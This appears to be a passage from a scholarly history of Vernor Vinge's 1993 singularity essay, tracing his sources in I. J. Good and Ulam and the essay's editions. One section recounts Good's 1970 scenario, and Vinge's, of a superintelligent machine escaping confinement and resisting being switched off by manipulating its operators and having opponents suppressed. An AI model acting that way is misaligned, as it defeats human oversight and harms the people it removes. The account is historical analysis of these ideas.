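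Joining page 33 to page 78 alters the meaning somewhat. Good's argument describes what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, but gives no reason to think that anyone will. His forecast is a separate judgement, and he introduces his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer", which he says is unavoidable in a paper on this subject. In Vinge's version, an ellipsis joins the two passages, which makes the forecast look like the last step of the argument.

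Good's other forecasts show how loose this opinion was. In the 1959 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. The forecast Vinge quotes is the most cautious of the three, because it allows until the end of the century and gives only better than even odds.

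Joining the passages also weakens the proviso a little. In the Conclusions, Good repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need make, but without the condition that it must be docile. In the paper, this summarizes a point he has already qualified. Vinge's extract puts the unqualified version directly after the qualified one and ends with it.

Vinge leaves out the end of Good's forecast, which gives the reason for it, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion. Nothing is lost there, because Good's argument has just explained this. But Vinge also leaves out the next sentence, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way," which is the closest Good comes in the paper to Vinge's own definition of the singularity. This second omission makes Good's view seem less like Vinge's than it was.

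Vinge deserves credit for keeping the proviso. Barrat observes that writers who quote the argument almost always leave it out, along with the sentence about survival that opens Good's paper. Vinge omits that sentence too. It isn't part of either passage he quotes, but without it the reader can't tell that Good was recommending the machine as well as predicting it.

### The charge that Good ignored the consequences

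Vinge complains that Good does not pursue the runaway's "most disturbing consequences". He remarks that the machine would not be a tool. He also calls the physical extinction of the human race one possibility, and suggests that it may not be the most frightening. He imagines minds equal to human ones working as components of larger minds, some only processing signals and others so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

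The complaint is true of the extract, where the only sign of danger is the condition that the machine be docile. But this is weak support for the complaint, because Vinge chose what to quote.

In the 1965 paper, directly after answering Bowden, Good asks what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. C. F. Carter had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good suggests that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10^17 pounds. But he says that "the sign is uncertain", so the value might be minus that amount. He thinks the human race might survive indefinitely, or it might "become redundant".

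In the same paragraph Good asks whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it is obsolete. He expects the machines to create social problems as well as solve them, and to be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". He says these matters seem to him "very real and urgent", but he gives them only this one paragraph before turning to the price of artificial neurons. He doesn't say how people might become redundant, or what would then happen to them. Vinge's wording is therefore accurate for the paper, because Good saw some of the disturbing consequences but did not pursue them.

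It is not accurate for Good's work as a whole. The first counterexample is *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), one of the references that Vinge dropped. The paper is a lecture that Good gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, when he worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. Barrat dates the idea of the intelligence explosion to Good's talks of 1962, nearly four years too late.

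Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for an artificial neural network that would learn to tell shapes apart. Good was not very impressed, and the first of Rosenblatt's main contributions he listed was the choice of a good name. On the last page he considers what would happen once someone had a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

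Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This works only if the research gives people useful early machines without bringing the explosion forward by as much, and Good does not consider whether it would. Still, he had stated the worst outcome, the goal that would avoid it and a way to gain time on a single page, six years before the paper that Vinge quotes.

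The 1962 essay has more detail about society and is much more cheerful. Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots. The machines would then have to make political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. People would listen as long as the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

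Good also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, which he called an oracle, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

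Two machines that settle the Cold War by merging on their own initiative are clearly not anyone's tools. But Good welcomes the merger, and does not ask whether either government would agree to it or how the United Nations would control the result. Good's essay supports Vinge to some extent, because it describes a consequence that Vinge would have found alarming, and Good does not seem alarmed by it.

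Good does seem alarmed eight years later in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which repeats his expectation of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and calls for an association to deal with the dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), reproduces the most important passages. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider them.

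In one of these passages, Good considers the suggestion that people could simply switch off the machine's power. He answers that the machine could recommend who should operate it, and advise paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, so that nobody could switch it off. Next it could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concludes that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

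This is very close to Vinge's argument against confinement, twenty-three years before Vinge made it. Vinge's prisoner escapes by giving the jailers "helpful advice", and Good's machine takes control by giving its operators sensible recommendations about staff. Good's version is better in one way, because his machine doesn't need to think a million times faster than people. A reasonable employer might accept each recommendation, and the danger comes from their combined effect. Vinge was unfair to Good when he described Drexler's confined machine as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", because Good had already explained why such caution would not be enough.

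Good also considered human extinction in 1970. If machines took over and people became redundant and finally extinct, he wrote, the society of machines might continue in a complex and interesting way. But if machines cannot be conscious, it would be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested in it. Good gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero. He still preferred it to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged those societies to have negative value. Vinge's essay contains nothing as bleak about human history. But Good's zombie world has no victims, and in these texts he does not consider Vinge's worst case, in which humanlike minds survive as components.

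Good was not always cautious after this. In 1982, according to lukeprog, he asked whether people had to solve the problems of philosophy before designing an ethical machine. He would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the solutions. This idea has the same weakness as the 1965 proviso, because people would have to trust the machine's answers before knowing it was trustworthy. But by then he had been writing about the dangers for more than twenty years, so the charge does not hold for his work as a whole.

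Late in his life, in a biographical note written in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". Vinge had made much the same argument about competition in 1993. Barrat, who received the note from Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton, presents it as a surprising change of heart in a man he had counted among the optimists. Good did change his mind, but less completely than Barrat suggests. He had already named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1959, and by 1998 he thought it the more likely one.

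## Which sources Vinge had read

Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the consequences of the runaway, but he had probably read only part of Good's paper by then. In 2003, ten years after first quoting it, he wrote that he had taken "a close look" at the paper and found it more insightful than his quotation suggested. How much his thesis owed to others also depends on when he read Ulam's memoir. If he took the word "singularity" from it, he was developing someone else's idea, but if he found the memoir years after he began using the word, he was attaching von Neumann's name to an idea he already had.

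### The 1982 panel and the *Omni* column

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in an interview published in 2003, that he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He said the same in other interviews from 2001 onwards, so the evidence for the panel is his own memory about twenty years later. He was a little unsure of the dates, since in the same answer to Blaschke he also said his concept went back to 1981.

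Vinge described the moment to the magazine *Locus* in 2001, in a passage now included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He realized on the panel that if people ever built a human-level intelligence, things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the future would be "in some sense unknowable". He said he was putting together ideas that he had been talking about and that "others had been talking about earlier", but he doesn't name the others.

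Vinge also met Moravec at the conference. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalls that Moravec "already knew all this" and objected only to the word "singularity". Moravec thought that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge had already mentioned this objection in a 2002 online discussion, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. Moravec doesn't point out in either account that von Neumann had used the word before. If he had, Vinge would probably have remembered it, since von Neumann was his most famous forerunner. But this inference rests only on what the accounts leave out, and Vinge gave the fuller one twenty-six years after the conference.

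Vinge used the word "singularity" in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for *Omni*. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) presents a scan of the page as the first use of the term in its present technological sense. The column is also the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which reprints five sentences from it. In them, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history will then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He adds that this prospect already troubles a number of science fiction writers, who need a nuclear war in the plot to keep a story set more than a century ahead intelligible.

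Vinge names no forerunner in these sentences. He could have named one in the other nine tenths, but his remarks to *Locus* suggest that he didn't. There he mentions no forerunners when he discusses the panel and the column, and says he "also tried to look at precursors" only when he comes to the NASA essay.

Vinge's comparison to a black hole in *Omni* is slight evidence that he did not take the word "singularity" from Ulam. Vinge taught mathematics and would have recognised Ulam's "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis, yet his own comparison comes from physics. He may have chosen it because his readers were more likely to know about black holes than about complex functions. The wording of the two passages is also faintly similar. Ulam wrote of a singularity in "the history of the race" and Vinge of one in "human history", and both say that something familiar ends there.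 Anyone who applied the word to history would probably write something similar, so this is little evidence that Vinge had seen Ulam's sentence by 1983.

Vinge's idea could also come to resemble von Neumann's without Ulam's influence. In "The Gentle Seduction", a story published in the magazine *Analog* in April 1989, Marc Stiegler introduces Singularity as a time "envisioned by Vernor and Vinge", as if Vinge were two people. It comes when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms everyone. This is closer to the accelerating progress in Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's superhuman intelligence, but the passage mentions only Vinge. Stiegler may simply have altered the idea in retelling it.

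### When he found Ulam and Good

In the *Locus* interview, Vinge came closest to saying when he found Ulam's sentence. He said that NASA asked him for a talk "in '92 or '93" and that he looked for precursors for the essay, and he then immediately mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In the 2002 *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, he said that he had "tried to research some history" for the essay. He said he had not found an earlier use of "singularity" in his own sense, though von Neumann "apparently used the term for something very similar".

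Vinge's remarks date his research for the essay to 1992 or early 1993, about ten years after the panel. They suggest that he found Ulam's sentence then, but he never quite says so, and he may have known the quotation for years before looking it up. The inference also depends entirely on Vinge's own account, and he had some interest in having thought of the word himself. Still, he repeatedly brought up von Neumann without being asked, which someone who wanted to hide a debt to him would not do.

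By then Vinge seems to have known Ulam's sentence mainly from memory. He told *Locus* that von Neumann thought progress would become so advanced that the situation would be "unknowable". In the 2008 interview he said that von Neumann envisioned progress too fast for people to understand. As in his 2005 talk, he was evidently reading his own main concern into Ulam's sentence. Orban said in the same interview that von Neumann and Ulam had developed the concept in the 1940s. Vinge did not question this, though Ulam gives no date for the conversation.

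There is less evidence about when Vinge read Good. Vinge told Blaschke that his first story sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", had already touched on the consequences of such a change in 1966. He then added, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper", and said that Good did a "very clear-cut job with these ideas". He placed the paper in the early 1960s, which is slightly too early for its publication but right for the first draft. "Discovered" implies that he found the paper after he had formed his own view. He must have found it by March 1993, when he quoted it, but he doesn't say how much earlier.

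He also told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress in the late twentieth century run into this problem "for the most part independently". This claim fits his account of himself and is plausible, because Good's argument has only a few steps and requires no special knowledge.

The two quotations do not seem to have mattered much to how Vinge thought about the singularity. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview published two years after the essay, Kelly (1995) asked him about the idea and described a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite. Vinge had a natural chance to bring up von Neumann, but he talked instead about machines that make smarter machines and about the rise of humans among the animals, and he mentioned neither Ulam nor Good.

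### The source list of 1993

Vinge headed his bibliography "Annotated Sources [and an occasional plea for bibliographical help]". The only plea concerns Good's Meta-Golden Rule. The other annotations show that he worked largely from the copies he had and admitted his doubts. He lists *Star Maker* in a 1961 paperback and infers from its foreword that Stapledon probably wrote it before 1937. His copy of *Dune* dates from 1985, so he adds that a magazine serialised the novel in the 1960s. He puts a question mark after the month for another serial, Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*. Two entries are personal communications, one from Platt and one from Kurt Thearling about the Thinking Machines workshop.

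The entries for Good and Ulam have no question marks. For Good's paper, Vinge gives the volume, both editors, the publisher and the full page range, 31 to 88. For Ulam's memoir, he gives the volume, number 3, part 2, the month and pages 1 to 49. Someone who had seen the sentence only as a quotation in another book would have needed a very thorough footnote to learn the number and part.

On the other hand, he got the title of the memoir wrong, though it is printed at the top of the first page, so the entry is not a careful transcription. Its other details are too exact for a vague recollection. Perhaps he had photocopied or noted only the page he needed and later described the article from memory, or he may have taken the details from a library catalogue or someone else's reference.

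Vinge gives no page number for his quotations from Good and Ulam. He does cite page 137 of Stent's book, so he could be precise when he had a passage in front of him. But he also gives no page for his closing quotation from the physicist Freeman Dyson, and for articles and short stories he usually gives the full page range. The missing page numbers are weak evidence that he did not have Good and Ulam to hand.

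At least one of Vinge's entries gives first an original publication that he had not used. In 1993 he listed Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" under the journal that first published it. He added that *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, had reprinted it with an excellent critique. The entry doesn't show which version he used, but in a note to the annotated text of 2003 he calls the anthology "my source for this reference".

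This shows that a full citation in Vinge's list doesn't prove he had seen the original. But he did tell readers about the anthology, *The Mind's I*, and he mentions no reprint or quoting author for Good or Ulam. That is slight evidence that he read both in the original, since he would probably have named another book if he had taken their words from it. However, he had a special reason to mention *The Mind's I*, because he was recommending its critique.

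### The close look of 2003

The best evidence about what Vinge had read is his first note of 2003. "In preparing these annotations, I took a close look at this paper," Vinge writes of Good's article. He reports that Good thought symbiosis between humans and machines might be a step toward the ultraintelligent machine. Good also proposed teams of humans and computers to play chess, and suggested shuffling the pieces' starting positions, which the world champion Garry Kasparov discussed in a 1998 interview.

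Vinge had made the first of these chess proposals in 1993. He observed in the essay that programs could already play better than almost all humans, and asked how much work anyone had done on using this power to help a human player. Good had proposed such teams twenty-eight years earlier, in the paper Vinge quoted a few pages before, but Vinge did not mention him in the chess passage.

Vinge most likely did not know about Good's chess passage in 1993. He had no reason to leave it out, since Good's support would have strengthened the proposal, and he was generous with credit elsewhere in the essay. He acknowledged Platt for a remark about AI enthusiasts' forecasts, and an unnamed reviewer for the worry that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. He may have read the passage long before and forgotten it, in which case his own proposal may have been an unconscious memory of Good's.

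The larger omission is Good's idea of human-machine symbiosis as an interim step. Vinge's main practical recommendation was intelligence amplification, which he presented as a neglected alternative to building AI directly, but he quoted Good only for predicting the ultraintelligent machine. Had he known about the interim step, he could have cited Good in support of both paths.

The simplest explanation is that Vinge read only parts of the paper, which would explain how he could quote it accurately and give its full page range without knowing what was in the rest. His two extracts come from the beginning of the second section and the first lines of the Conclusions, where someone short of time would look in a paper of nearly sixty pages, most of it about nerve cells. He also didn't use Good's remark about science fiction, which comes straight after the first extract and would have suited his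 argument.

Vinge may also have worked from old notes. He remembered hearing about an idea of Good's in the 1960s, and he could have copied the two passages into a notebook and kept the reference but not the paper. This would also explain why the quotation omits Good's three references without an ellipsis, since people often leave references out of private notes. But many writers also leave them out in print, and "I've discovered" doesn't sound like someone returning to a paper he knew in his youth.

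Someone had certainly checked the quotation from Good by 2003, because the annotated text has a bracketed note where Good's references had been, and writing it required the original or a very full transcript. Vinge probably added the note during his close look. He apparently did not go back to Ulam's memoir in the same way, since its title is still wrong in the new list of references.

Vinge left his criticism in the annotated text after reading Good's paper properly, perhaps because he thought its single paragraph on social consequences was too brief to change his mind.

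### Books that might have supplied the quotations

Vinge could also have taken the quotations from a secondary source. Four non-fiction works in his list are candidates, and he had presumably read at least part of each.

Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) is the most promising source. Vinge cites it in his comments on von Neumann to support the claim that progress without superhuman intelligence would bring a glut of technical riches. He also cites page 137, where Stent says the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his own projections. The book came out four years after Good's paper, so Stent might well have mentioned Good when he raised the subject.

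Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) both discuss machines that surpass people, so either might include Good's definition. Moravec could also have told Vinge about Good in person, since by Vinge's account Moravec already knew the ideas in 1982. *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, seems a less likely source, because Vinge cites it only on whether life could last as long as the universe. Among books Vinge doesn't cite, Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular book about the future of computers, is a possible source for Good but an unlikely one for Ulam.

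None of the five books has been tested yet as a source, so it is still unknown whether Vinge found either quotation in one of them. The only evidence for an intermediary is that suitable books existed and that Vinge used an anthology for Searle.

Vinge quotes both Good's definition and the forecast from the Conclusions, so if one of these books has only the definition, it can't have been his sole source. A text from before 1993 that joined the same two passages, left out the same three references and stopped at the same word could hardly match by coincidence. Vinge copied Ulam's sentence correctly, so the best marker of its source is the wrong title he gave the memoir. A book that also called it a "Tribute to John von Neumann" would be a strong candidate.

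The doubled word in "any any man" doesn't help identify Vinge's source. In the copy on his university's server, the second "any" begins a new line, where typists often repeat a word, so the error most likely arose when somebody typed or rearranged the quotation.

The intermediary may have been a person rather than a book. In his plea for help, Vinge writes that "through the help of the net" he had found pointers to works related to Good's rule. He was therefore asking people online about Good while he prepared the essay, and they were sending him references. He also praises the "group mind" of Usenet, the discussion network, and thanks two colleagues, John Carroll of San Diego State and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems, for discussing the draft with him. Any of these people could have sent him Ulam's sentence or Good's lines. This is a guess, but asking people online is the only research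 method Vinge describes in the essay.

It is also unclear whether anyone had put the two quotations together before 1993. A text on the Lifeboat Foundation's website credits Vinge with combining the separate parts of the modern concept that year, including the word "singularity", but this is a later writer's judgement and doesn't show that nobody had done it earlier. Vinge's own account gives better, though indirect, support for crediting him. He said he had looked for precursors himself, which he would have had less need to do if he had found the quotations already paired.

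### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge also relied on Good for the Meta-Golden Rule, but he had no written source for it. He first mentions the rule when describing the worst case, in which minds equal to human ones survive as components of larger ones. He paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors," calls it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea," and says that most of his friends don't believe it.

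The paradox is easiest to see with three beings of very different power, such as a superhuman machine, a person and a dog. Under the ordinary Golden Rule, people should treat one another as they would like to be treated. They can repay kindness and punish its absence, so even selfish people benefit from following the rule. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, the person should treat the dog as the person would like the machine to treat people. The dog can't do much in return, and the machine has made no bargain with anyone, which is why Vinge found the "game-theoretic payoff" so hard to explain.

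He tentatively answers that if people were able to follow the rule, that might bear on "the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". On this view, kindness to animals is evidence that a powerful being can be kind to a weaker one without a reward, which makes kindness from other powerful beings a little more likely, but it isn't a way to secure kindness from a superhuman machine. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one species and the machines might be nothing like people. By the same reasoning, the way people have mostly treated animals can be a reason for pessimism.

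Despite these doubts, Vinge returns to the rule at the end of the essay. He thinks that good and evil, as people now understand them, depend on separate minds that communicate slowly, and that the new era will be too different for them. But he believes some notions of ethics would still apply. He sees "glimmerings" of these in the Meta-Golden Rule, an idea he could not trace, and perhaps in rules that distinguish self from others by how fast they can communicate.

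In his plea for help, Vinge writes that he can't find the source but has "the clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s". He says "hearing", so he may never have read it. Online correspondents had pointed him to writings on metalaw by Andrew Haley and G. Harry Stine, including Stine's February 1980 article in *Analog* about how to get along with extraterrestrials.

Metalaw is a different idea from the Meta-Golden Rule. According to Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012), Haley, an attorney, coined the term in 1956 for a system of laws to govern relations between all intelligent species. Time magazine reported his speech on the subject to an astronautical congress in Rome, where he argued that the Golden Rule might fail with beings of another kind, and that people should treat them "as they desire to be treated". The Meta-Golden Rule relies on the assumption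 Haley warned against, that others want what we want, because it uses a person's own wishes as the guide to treating a dog. It also depends on a difference in rank, which Haley's rule does not.

A much closer match appears in the Roman philosopher Seneca's forty-seventh letter to Lucilius, written nearly two thousand years ago, which discusses how masters should treat their slaves. In Richard Gummere's English translation, the core of his advice is "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Vinge's version differs only in the last word. Seneca also imagines a reader who objects that he has no master, and replies that the reader may yet have one, which suits Vinge's subject well.

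The resemblance doesn't show where Vinge got the rule. Good may have borrowed it from Seneca and renamed it, or he may have thought of it himself and worded it similarly because there are few ways to put the idea in one sentence. Vinge could also have read Seneca's advice and later attributed it to Good. This is less likely because he remembered both Good's name and the title "Meta-Golden Rule", but after thirty years he could have combined two separate memories.

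The rule is missing from the works by Good where one might most expect it. It is very probably not in the 1965 paper, because Vinge had looked at that closely by 2003 and still could not give a reference. It is also not in Good's 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. That essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, 1962), an anthology Good edited, which contains more than a hundred short pieces, many by him. The anthology's subject index has no entry for a golden rule, though it could easily miss a passing remark.

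In his introduction to the anthology, Good wrote that an idea with nowhere to appear is likely to be lost unless its "saintly or drunken originator gives it away free in conversation". He also proposed a theory of how to assign credit for ideas, which he called "kudology". If he shared the Meta-Golden Rule in conversation or in a lecture, there may be no printed source.

Good's Meta-Golden Rule does not appear in *The Chief Entities* (Good, 1980), an article on extraterrestrials that was its most likely printed source. The article does cover related ideas. Good imagines that ancient and vastly superior beings govern the galaxy, sympathize with all forms of life and keep humanity in a kind of zoo. He also discusses how people should treat machines they might find on the Moon, and thinks people would destroy them with a better conscience if they believed the machines were not conscious. He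 expected galactic politics to depend more on "fear of retaliation" than on ethics until humanity reached cosmic maturity.

However, the 1980 text is a shortened revision of earlier versions that Good published as "The Human Preserve" in 1964, "Life Outside the Earth" in 1965, "The Cosmic Club" in 1968 and "The Chief Entities" in 1969. These are the best places to look next, because they all date from the decade that Vinge remembered and any of them could contain a sentence that Good later cut. So far, Vinge's memory is the only evidence that the rule was Good's.

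By 2003 Vinge was less confident. In the annotated text, he says only that he believes Good "had something to say about this", and admits he can't find the reference. He also dropped the rule from the closing remarks, leaving only the suggestion about communication.

In *The Chief Entities*, Good also explains the ultraintelligent machine and says that an "intelligence explosion" will clearly follow. If Vinge learned of the rule from an early version of this article, or from someone who had read one, he may have picked up the intelligence explosion at the same time and forgotten where it came from. Two of the four versions are older than "Bookworm, Run!", but most of the versions appeared in British periodicals that a young American would seldom have seen. The only sign that Vinge knew any of Good's ideas before 1982 is his memory of the rule, which concerns ethics rather than the intelligence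 explosion.

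## The editions of the essay and how they differ

Vinge's plea for help with the Meta-Golden Rule is in some editions of the essay and missing from others, and so is the doubled word in his quotation from Good. To work out where a later writer found the pair, one has to know which edition contains what. There are at least seven versions:

- The symposium proceedings, numbered CP-10129, have the essay on pages 11 to 22, with 30 sources. NASA's catalogue dates them December 1, 1993.
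- The university copy, on San Diego State University's server, has the same text and the same 30 sources. It has no date of posting.
- The revised web text has 32 sources. One complete copy is Vinge's *The Singularity* (1993), which also has no date of posting.
- The magazine text, "Technological Singularity", appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*.
- KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, posted the essay in February 2001. The copy now on Kurzweil's site, Vinge's *What is the Singularity?* (1993), is the revised web text without its abstract, and the only date on it is that of the symposium.
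- The annotated text is the magazine text with comments that Vinge added in 2003.
- *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that Max More and Natasha Vita-More edited, printed the annotated text in 2013, on pages 365 to 375.

### From the symposium to the magazine

Few people probably read the essay in the proceedings, which NASA sent on microfiche to depository libraries, the libraries that keep US government publications. The shipping list number begins with 94. If that stands for 1994, readers of *Whole Earth Review* may have had the essay first, since the Electronic Newsstand, an online service for magazines, dated the issue containing it December 10, 1993.

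The lines in the proceedings and the university copy end at the same words on page after page, and in both, a line break separates the two "any"s. NASA therefore probably reproduced pages that Vinge had formatted himself. If so, the repeated word was already in his file.

Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, was guest editor of the magazine issue. He writes in his headnote to Vinge's article that he had asked for something on Vinge's current views. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and "in due course he revised the piece and sent it along". Brand does not say in the headnote who made the cuts.

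The revised web text gives some idea of how the essay changed between the proceedings and the magazine. It shares many new wordings with the magazine. For example, both have the imaginary prisoner "locked in your home", while the proceedings have "confined to your house". But the web text also has much that the magazine lacks, including the abstract, the Meta-Golden Rule, a passage about a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and the doubled "any".

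The simplest explanation is that the revised web text is close to what Vinge sent to Brand, and that Vinge or the magazine's editors then shortened it. In that case, Vinge still wanted the Meta-Golden Rule in the essay when he revised it, and it was cut along with much else to fit the magazine. He could instead have merged the two texts afterwards, but then he would have had to put back an error that the magazine had corrected. Either way, somebody added the present headnote later, because it mentions the magazine's version as already published.

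The source numbers changed because Vinge added Asimov's story "Runaround" as number 3, which raised every later number by one. Good's paper went from 10 to 11 and Ulam's memoir from 27 to 28. Vinge also added a 32nd source, a work of his own "to appear", with a smiley in place of the details. In the entry for Searle, he already calls *The Mind's I* "my source for this reference", so he had admitted this before the notes of 2003.

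Moravec's website has a copy of the magazine text. In both that copy and the Electronic Newsstand's file, the words "predicted", "nature" and "might" each have a stray space at the same point. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the files must have a common source or one must come from the other. It's harder to say which. Moravec's copy has the note number after Good's name and the Newsstand's file doesn't, which suggests that Moravec's copy came from an earlier file, but anyone could have added the number from the list of notes.

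### The annotated text of 2003

Vinge dates his comments in one of them, where he writes, "Now in 2003, I still think this time-range statement is reasonable." It is unclear where they first appeared. The credit line in Vinge's 2013 printing gives only the essay's original title, the symposium, and an address on the university's server. But the text that follows has the magazine's title, lacks the abstract, and follows the magazine's wording almost throughout. The address probably leads to the university copy, which has none of the comments.

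The magazine later called *Whole Earth* seems the most likely place to find the first printing, since the annotated text is based on its version, but this is a guess from the wording.

The annotated text adds more than comments to the magazine text. The magazine cut the source entries down to essentials, while the 2013 printing has the reprint details from the revised web text, along with a remark that Asimov describes how he developed his robot stories. Whoever prepared the annotated text had both the longer list and the magazine article, as Vinge would have.

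### Permission to copy

The version in the proceedings has no notice about copying. NASA's catalogue lists the whole volume as a US government work that the public may use, but Vinge worked for a state university and claimed the copyright in every other version.

In the university copy, Vinge permits anyone to copy, translate and distribute the entire article in any medium, as long as the copy is verbatim and keeps the permission notice. The notice on the revised web text and the magazine text allows reproduction only for noncommercial purposes, and only if the copy is complete and includes the notice.

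Anyone with a website could therefore post the essay without writing to Vinge or paying a publisher, and many people did. The arts network FoAM has the revised web text in its online library. A Thai university has a copy, Vinge (1993), on a reading list. A website about MRI scanning hosts *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a January 2022 printout of a page from another site. The technology news site The Decoder reprinted the essay under the university copy's headnote, with a picture from the image generator Midjourney.

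Vinge also noted on his list of nonfiction that he had been told of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. One was on a site about web hosting and the other on a site for discount codes, so the translators may mainly have wanted a link from a university page.

It's hard to say how much the notice helped the essay spread, since people also copy essays without permission, and the copy on Kurzweil's site no longer has the notice. But the notice clearly affected what people copied, because anyone who followed its terms had to take the whole essay, including the two quotations and Vinge's warning that von Neumann seemed to mean normal progress. Taken literally, "verbatim" also ruled out correcting errors such as "any any man", so the notice helped to preserve the essay's mistakes.

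### The passage with the pair in four texts

| Place | Proceedings and university copy | Revised web text | Magazine text | 2013 printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1950s | "there were very few who saw it" | "there were very few who saw it" | "very few saw it" | "very few foresaw it" |
| Ulam's sentence | "ever accelerating" | "ever accelerating" | "ever-accelerating" | "ever-accelerating" |
| Comment on von Neumann | "he is still thinking" | "he is thinking" | "he is thinking" | "he is thinking" |
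| Good's definition | "any any man" | "any any man" | "any man" | "any man" |
| After "left far behind" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Ellipsis and a bracketed note that Good cites three earlier papers |
| Number of Ulam's memoir | 27 | 28 | 1 | None, cited by author and year |
| Meta-Golden Rule, later in the essay | Twice | Twice | Absent | Once |

Most of these changes don't affect the argument, but two slightly alter what Vinge claims about von Neumann. In the proceedings, von Neumann is "still" thinking of normal progress, which suggests that he was approaching Vinge's idea but had not quite reached it. Without "still", the two ideas are just different, which fits the evidence better. The change to "foresaw" has the opposite effect, because it presents von Neumann, the only example Vinge gives, as having predicted something rather than noticed it. Either Vinge or an editor may have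 chosen the word.

The magazine version also cut all of Vinge's later mentions of Good, in connection with Drexler and the Meta-Golden Rule, so Good appears there only alongside von Neumann. The rule came back in the annotated text as a separate paragraph, apparently one of the 2003 comments.

### How strong each marker is

Wording can be evidence of copying only where it departs from the original. Ulam wrote "ever accelerating" without a hyphen, so a later writer who also omits it may have used the memoir, the proceedings or either web text. A hyphen is only very weak evidence that a writer used the magazine, because many copy-editors would add one without having seen that version.

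"Any any man" is much stronger evidence, because two people are unlikely to double the same word in the same sentence independently. A writer who has it almost certainly took the quotation from the proceedings, one of the web texts, or someone who had copied them. If the writer also kept Vinge's source number for Good, that number (10 or 11) shows which text the quotation came from.

The source lists contain another error of this kind. The university copy and the revised web text both give the publisher of Dyson's book as "Harper && Row", with two ampersands, while the proceedings have one. The revised web text therefore seems to descend from Vinge's electronic file rather than from the printed proceedings. Few later writers would cite Dyson's book alongside the pair, so the error is more useful for sorting the editions than for tracing which one a later writer used.

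Some errors appear in only one copy of the essay. On FoAM's site, the phrase "a PhD human" has a question mark after "PhD", probably because the software mistook a word with a capital in the middle for a link to a missing page. The copy on Kurzweil's site has "still — shorter time scale", where a hyphen has become a dash. Either error in a later quotation would be strong evidence that the writer used that copy. But neither is in the passage containing the two quotations, so a writer who borrowed only those would not reproduce the errors.

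The bracketed note in Good's text is as useful a marker as the doubled word. Vinge writes in it that Good "cites three of his earlier papers", and it appears only in the annotated text. "Foresaw" is a weaker marker because it is an ordinary word in Vinge's own sentence, so it helps only when a writer quotes or closely follows that sentence.

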